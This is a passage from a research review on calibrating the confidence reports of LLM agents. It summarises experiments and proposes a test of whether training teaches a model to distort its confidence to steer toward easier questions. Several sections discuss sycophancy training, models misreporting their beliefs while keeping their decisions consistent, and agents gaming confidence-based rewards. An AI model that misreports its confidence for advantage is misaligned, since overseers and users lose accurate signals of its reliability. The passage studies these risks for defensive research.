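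The untrained model's word probabilities were a good predictor too, and on ALFWorld they were better than the trained model's reported confidence. But training made word probabilities a much worse predictor on TextWorld and WebShop, where their AUROC fell to 0.40 and 0.43. A developer who already monitors word probabilities may therefore lose a useful signal by training the model to report its confidence.

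Hathidara also compared six confidence rewards on WebShop. Training with them gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 0.56 without any confidence reward. One of the six, absolute error, is not a proper scoring rule, because an agent whose actual confidence is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so the similar results don't show whether absolute error distorted their values.

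### Live training in ALFWorld

Hathidara then had the agent learn from its own attempts in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Four versions of the reward included a confidence term, and a control rewarded only success and format. In the table, early steps are the first three steps of each attempt.

| Reward | Task success | AUROC, early steps | ECE | Brier reward | Success in the most confident tenth of early steps |
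|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.750 | 49% |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.747 | 47% |
| Brier + spread | 19.4% | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.948 | 56% |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 19.7% | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.946 | 61% |
| Brier + dispersion | 18.9% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 64% |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.953 | 66% |

Calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. Most of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to a successful attempt. The agent's average reported confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always reported 0.05 would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier reward of about 0.95, as high as that of the trained agents. In the early steps, the trained agents' Brier reward was 0.84 to 0.86,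 compared with about 0.84 for a constant report. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of learning, because a constant report has an AUROC of 0.5.

A report can predict success because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the step number gives the outcome away. Hathidara separated these explanations with three comparisons:

- Between tasks: the agent's average confidence on each task, which mainly reflects difficulty.
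- Within a task: successful against failed attempts at the same task, which removes difficulty.
- Within a task at the same step: the same comparison with step number removed as well.

Between tasks, AUROC in the early steps rose from 0.83 to 0.85–0.90, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Within tasks, it was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 afterwards, and none of the changes was significant. Removing step number as well did not change this conclusion. Hathidara had chosen in advance the early within-task comparison as the main test, and no version of the reward passed it. However, each before-and-after comparison included only 7 to 13 tasks with both successes and failures, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

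The agent therefore seems to have learned which tasks it will fail, rather than which attempts. It also learned to recognise those tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent, when it always wrote its most probable response, reported a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step every time. After training, the first reports had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. One likely reason is that when all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the confidence at every step, whatever happened in each attempt. A supervisor who sees a low first report would then do better to give the task to someone else than to restart the agent.

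The practical benefit was uneven. Success among the most confident early steps rose, but choosing the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 36% before training and 35% or 36% afterwards. In TextWorld, live training improved the early within-task comparison, but Hathidara couldn't tell whether this came from the confidence reward or from the agent stating its confidence more consistently. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent almost never succeeded.

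Each version of the live reward had only one training run, and none used the Brier reward alone. The spread term adds 0.4c(1 − c), which is highest at a report of 0.5. With this term, an agent with belief q does best to report

(q + 0.2)/1.4,

which is about 0.18 for a belief of 0.05. This may explain much of the remaining error in the first version, where the average report was 0.16. The dispersion term rewards reports that are far from the average for the same task, so the agent gains by exaggerating such differences. Balancing gives successes and failures equal total weight. If two of six attempts succeed and the agent can't tell which, it then does best to report 0.5 instead of 0.33. The live experiments thus show that an agent can learn from final outcomes, but they don't test a proper scoring rule.

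### Rewards for the current answer or step

Other methods train confidence against the correctness of the current answer or step. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO makes confidence a worse guide to which answers are right because it assigns credit from the reward alone, ignoring the model's uncertainty. Their method, CAPO, computes confidence from the model's word probabilities and includes it in the credit, using a smooth approximation of AUROC. They report that CAPO improves calibration while keeping accuracy high, but they tested it mainly on mathematics, not on agents that act over many steps.

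Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that an agent's tools affect its calibration. Web search made agents more overconfident, whether they were prompted to search or trained to with reinforcement learning. Running code made agents less overconfident, and those trained with reinforcement learning did best. A likely explanation is that search results are noisy but look like evidence, while a program that crashes gives clear feedback. The researchers therefore designed a confidence reward for agents that use search. An agent's calibration on coding tasks may thus be a poor guide to its calibration on research tasks.

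### Calibrators for whole attempts

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) leave the agent unchanged and predict whether it succeeded from a record of the whole attempt. They compute 48 features from the probabilities the agent gave its own words, such as how much these vary within a step and how they change from one step to the next. A simple formula, fitted to a few hundred attempts or fewer, turns the features into a single probability of success. The table compares this probability with the agent's stated confidence.

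| Test | ECE, stated → calibrator | Brier reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.48 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.66 → 0.03 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.64 |

On HLE, the calibrator almost eliminated the calibration error but ranked attempts only slightly better, so it mainly corrected the agent's general overconfidence. On the other two tests, it also separated successes from failures much better. With small training sets, the simple formula was more reliable than neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input.

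The calibrator needs access to word probabilities, and in these tests it scored only finished attempts, when it was too late for anyone to step in. Rewarding the agent for a high calibrator score would also create an incentive to mislead, because the agent could learn to produce word probabilities that look like those of a successful attempt.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated chance of success gives a supervisor more information than a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. They also measured the gap between the stated chance and the actual success rate at each stage. A positive gap in the table means the agent was overconfident.

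| Model and tasks | Task success | Early gap | Late gap | Which ranked attempts better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | Step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | Step number |

Every model became overconfident late in its attempts. An attempt that has used most of its steps has usually gone wrong, so confidence should fall, but the models' stated confidence did not fall enough. Averaging over all steps can hide this problem because early underconfidence partly cancels late overconfidence.

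In ALFWorld, Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so it was usually higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. Fitting a curve to correct it reduced the calibration error to below 0.001, but only because the corrected confidence was almost the same at every step.

Lin and colleagues also located the first mistake in each ALFWorld attempt, using a planning program that computes the remaining distance to the goal. The first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in their action at that step averaged about 0.85. They later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these attempts but completed the task in at most 10%, often because too few steps remained. A warning would therefore have to come early, when the models were still confident.

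The researchers say the comparison is meant to show how to evaluate agents, not to rank methods. They left out the calibrator from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, so we don't know whether it would beat the step counter on these tasks.

### When the user pushes back

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how pressure from a user affects calibration. After a model answered a factual question, a simulated user sent persuasive messages until the model changed its answer. The table gives the calibration error for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA before and after the first such message.

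| Source of the confidence | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the answer's words, given the conversation | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the answer's words, given only the question | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Calibrator fitted to all turns together | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| MTCal (calibrator fitted to each turn) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Persuasion made the model overconfident, and many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 24% of the conversations in which confidence rose, the answer went from right to wrong. The third row suggests that the model became overconfident because the persuasive message made the new answer's words more probable without making the answer more likely to be right. Computing the probability from the original question alone removes most of the extra error.

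MTCal is a small network that reads the model's internal activations. It groups the answers from each turn by the probability of their words and learns to predict each group's accuracy. Its calibration error stayed below 0.10 on three sets of questions and three models. The Brier reward improved much less. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.80 over all turns, compared with 0.78 for the word probabilities.

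Zhang, Li and colleagues also used MTCal to make the model harder to mislead. Their method, ConfChat, scores each candidate for the next piece of text by combining its probability with MTCal's confidence. In later turns, it also considers candidates from the first turn. This raised accuracy by about 1.3% in the first turn and kept it fairly stable afterwards, but it required extra computation for every candidate. The test included only users who push the model to change its answer. The weight on the first answer could make the model less likely to accept a valid correction.

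A model can also learn to give in to users during training. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Subramanyam Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for using confident language. Its ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. After Sahoo corrected each model's probabilities with a fitted formula, the sycophantic model's error was 0.042, compared with 0.060 for the original. These results are only weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't harm calibration, because the training was short and the original model often resisted wrong suggestions. Sahoo also measured the answer options' probabilities with no user present, so the test would miss a model that becomes overconfident only when someone disagrees with it.

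### When the user gives useful hints

A model's confidence should change when a conversation adds evidence, but not when it adds filler. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guessing games. One model knew a secret object or city and gave a hint each turn, and another guessed until it was right and the hints ruled out every other answer. The researchers then replayed the same conversations to four models and recorded their guesses and confidence after each hint.

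When the models stated their confidence as a number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the stages of a game ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The researchers got better results by asking the model whether the hints were enough to prove that the guess was the only possible answer, and using the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the gap from 0.60 to 0.13 for objects and from 0.66 to 0.05 for cities. The method worked less well in some cases, such as objects with Qwen2.5-72B, where the gap was still 0.46.

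To separate the effect of evidence from that of conversation length, the experiment replaced some hints with an exchange that added no information, such as asking whether the hint was valid and answering yes. The table shows the confidence of two models in the city game.

| Model and question | Before the turn | After filler | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, "Are the hints sufficient?" | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
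| Qwen2.5-72B, "Is the answer true?" | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, "Are the hints sufficient?" | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Llama's confidence moved in the right direction, but Qwen became more confident after filler when asked whether its answer was true, and less confident after a real hint when asked whether the hints were sufficient. Putting all the hints into one summary hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered the smaller Qwen model's average confidence that the hints were sufficient from 0.63 to 0.13 in the object game.

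The researchers also scored how consistently confidence rose from turn to turn. This score is reasonable for their games because they kept only conversations that ended in a correct guess. It would be a poor training target in general, since a surprising hint should lower a well-calibrated model's confidence. The models also could not influence which hints came next.

### Do reports match decisions?

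A model with a low calibration error may still use information in its decisions that it leaves out of its reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

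If the reported probability reflects all the model's information about the disease, then also knowing the model's decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. It reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

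A second test checked whether decisions shift towards treating the patient as ill when the reported probability rises. Only one combination clearly failed. Together, the results suggest that stronger models report the beliefs behind their decisions fairly accurately. But as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated model could pass both tests by misreporting its belief and choosing decisions to match the false report.

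### An experiment on steering

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), an agent's stated confidence affects what it does next. If its confidence in an action falls below a threshold, usually set at 0.8 or higher, it reconsiders the action and drafts three alternatives. The agent also keeps its earlier doubts in memory. On ALFWorld, this reduced the calibration error of its final report from 0.31 to 0.17. The researchers prompted the agent rather than training it, so no reward encouraged it to misreport. If it were trained with a reward for completing the task, however, it could learn to report low confidence whenever a second try would help.

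None of these experiments tests whether a model will distort its confidence to get easier questions. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose prompts offered models a benefit for being selected, and from Farquhar and colleagues, whose models learned to make their second task easier but did not report confidence. A small version of the adaptive quiz could test for this distortion directly.

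Suppose a model answers two questions in turn and reports its confidence after each answer. The trainer draws the second question from an easy set, where the model succeeds about 95% of the time, or a hard set, where it succeeds about 50% of the time. She trains only the confidence reports and keeps the answers fixed, so the model can't fail on purpose. She starts with a model already calibrated on single answers and uses the Brier reward for both reports. The five conditions differ in how she chooses the second question and which scores reinforce the first report.

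| Second question if the first report is 0.6 or more | Second question if it is lower | Credit for the first report | Predicted first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Easy | Both scores | Just under 0.6 for beliefs of 0.6 or more |
| Easy | Hard | Both scores | 0.6 for beliefs between about 0.15 and 0.6 |
| Random | Random | Both scores | Honest |
| Hard | Easy | First score only | Honest |
| Easy | Hard | First score only | Honest |

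The trainer then gives all the trained models the same new questions with the same fixed answers. For each kind of credit, she takes the share of first reports at or above 0.6 when high reports lead to easy questions, and subtracts the same share when high reports lead to hard ones. The difference is the steering score. General overconfidence raises both shares, so it largely cancels out. An honest model has a steering score of zero, and a model that steers whenever doing so increases its reward has a score close to 1.

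Five training runs per condition would show how much the results vary by chance. The result would count as distortion if three things happened:

- The steering score was clearly above zero with credit for both scores, and clearly lower with credit for the first score only.
- The first reports earned a lower Brier reward than in the random condition.
- The two reports together earned a higher total than in the random condition.

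A steering score near zero would be harder to interpret. A calibrated model may rarely report 0.59 when it believes 0.8, so training may have few false reports to reinforce. The trainer should therefore record how often first reports cross the cut-off during training. If they almost never do, she could repeat the experiment with a starting model whose reports vary more.

She could also borrow an idea from Yamin and colleagues and ask each trained model about the same answers in a separate conversation, telling it that no second question will follow. If its reports are honest there, it has learned to misreport only when doing so helps it. If they are still distorted, the training has changed how it reports confidence in general, and users would get false reports even when misreporting doesn't help the model.

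A harder version would replace the cut-off with a gradual rule, in which the first report sets the probability that the second question is easy. The best report then differs from the model's belief by only about 0.10 and gains about 0.01. This version would test whether training responds to the weak incentives that ordinary conversations might create.
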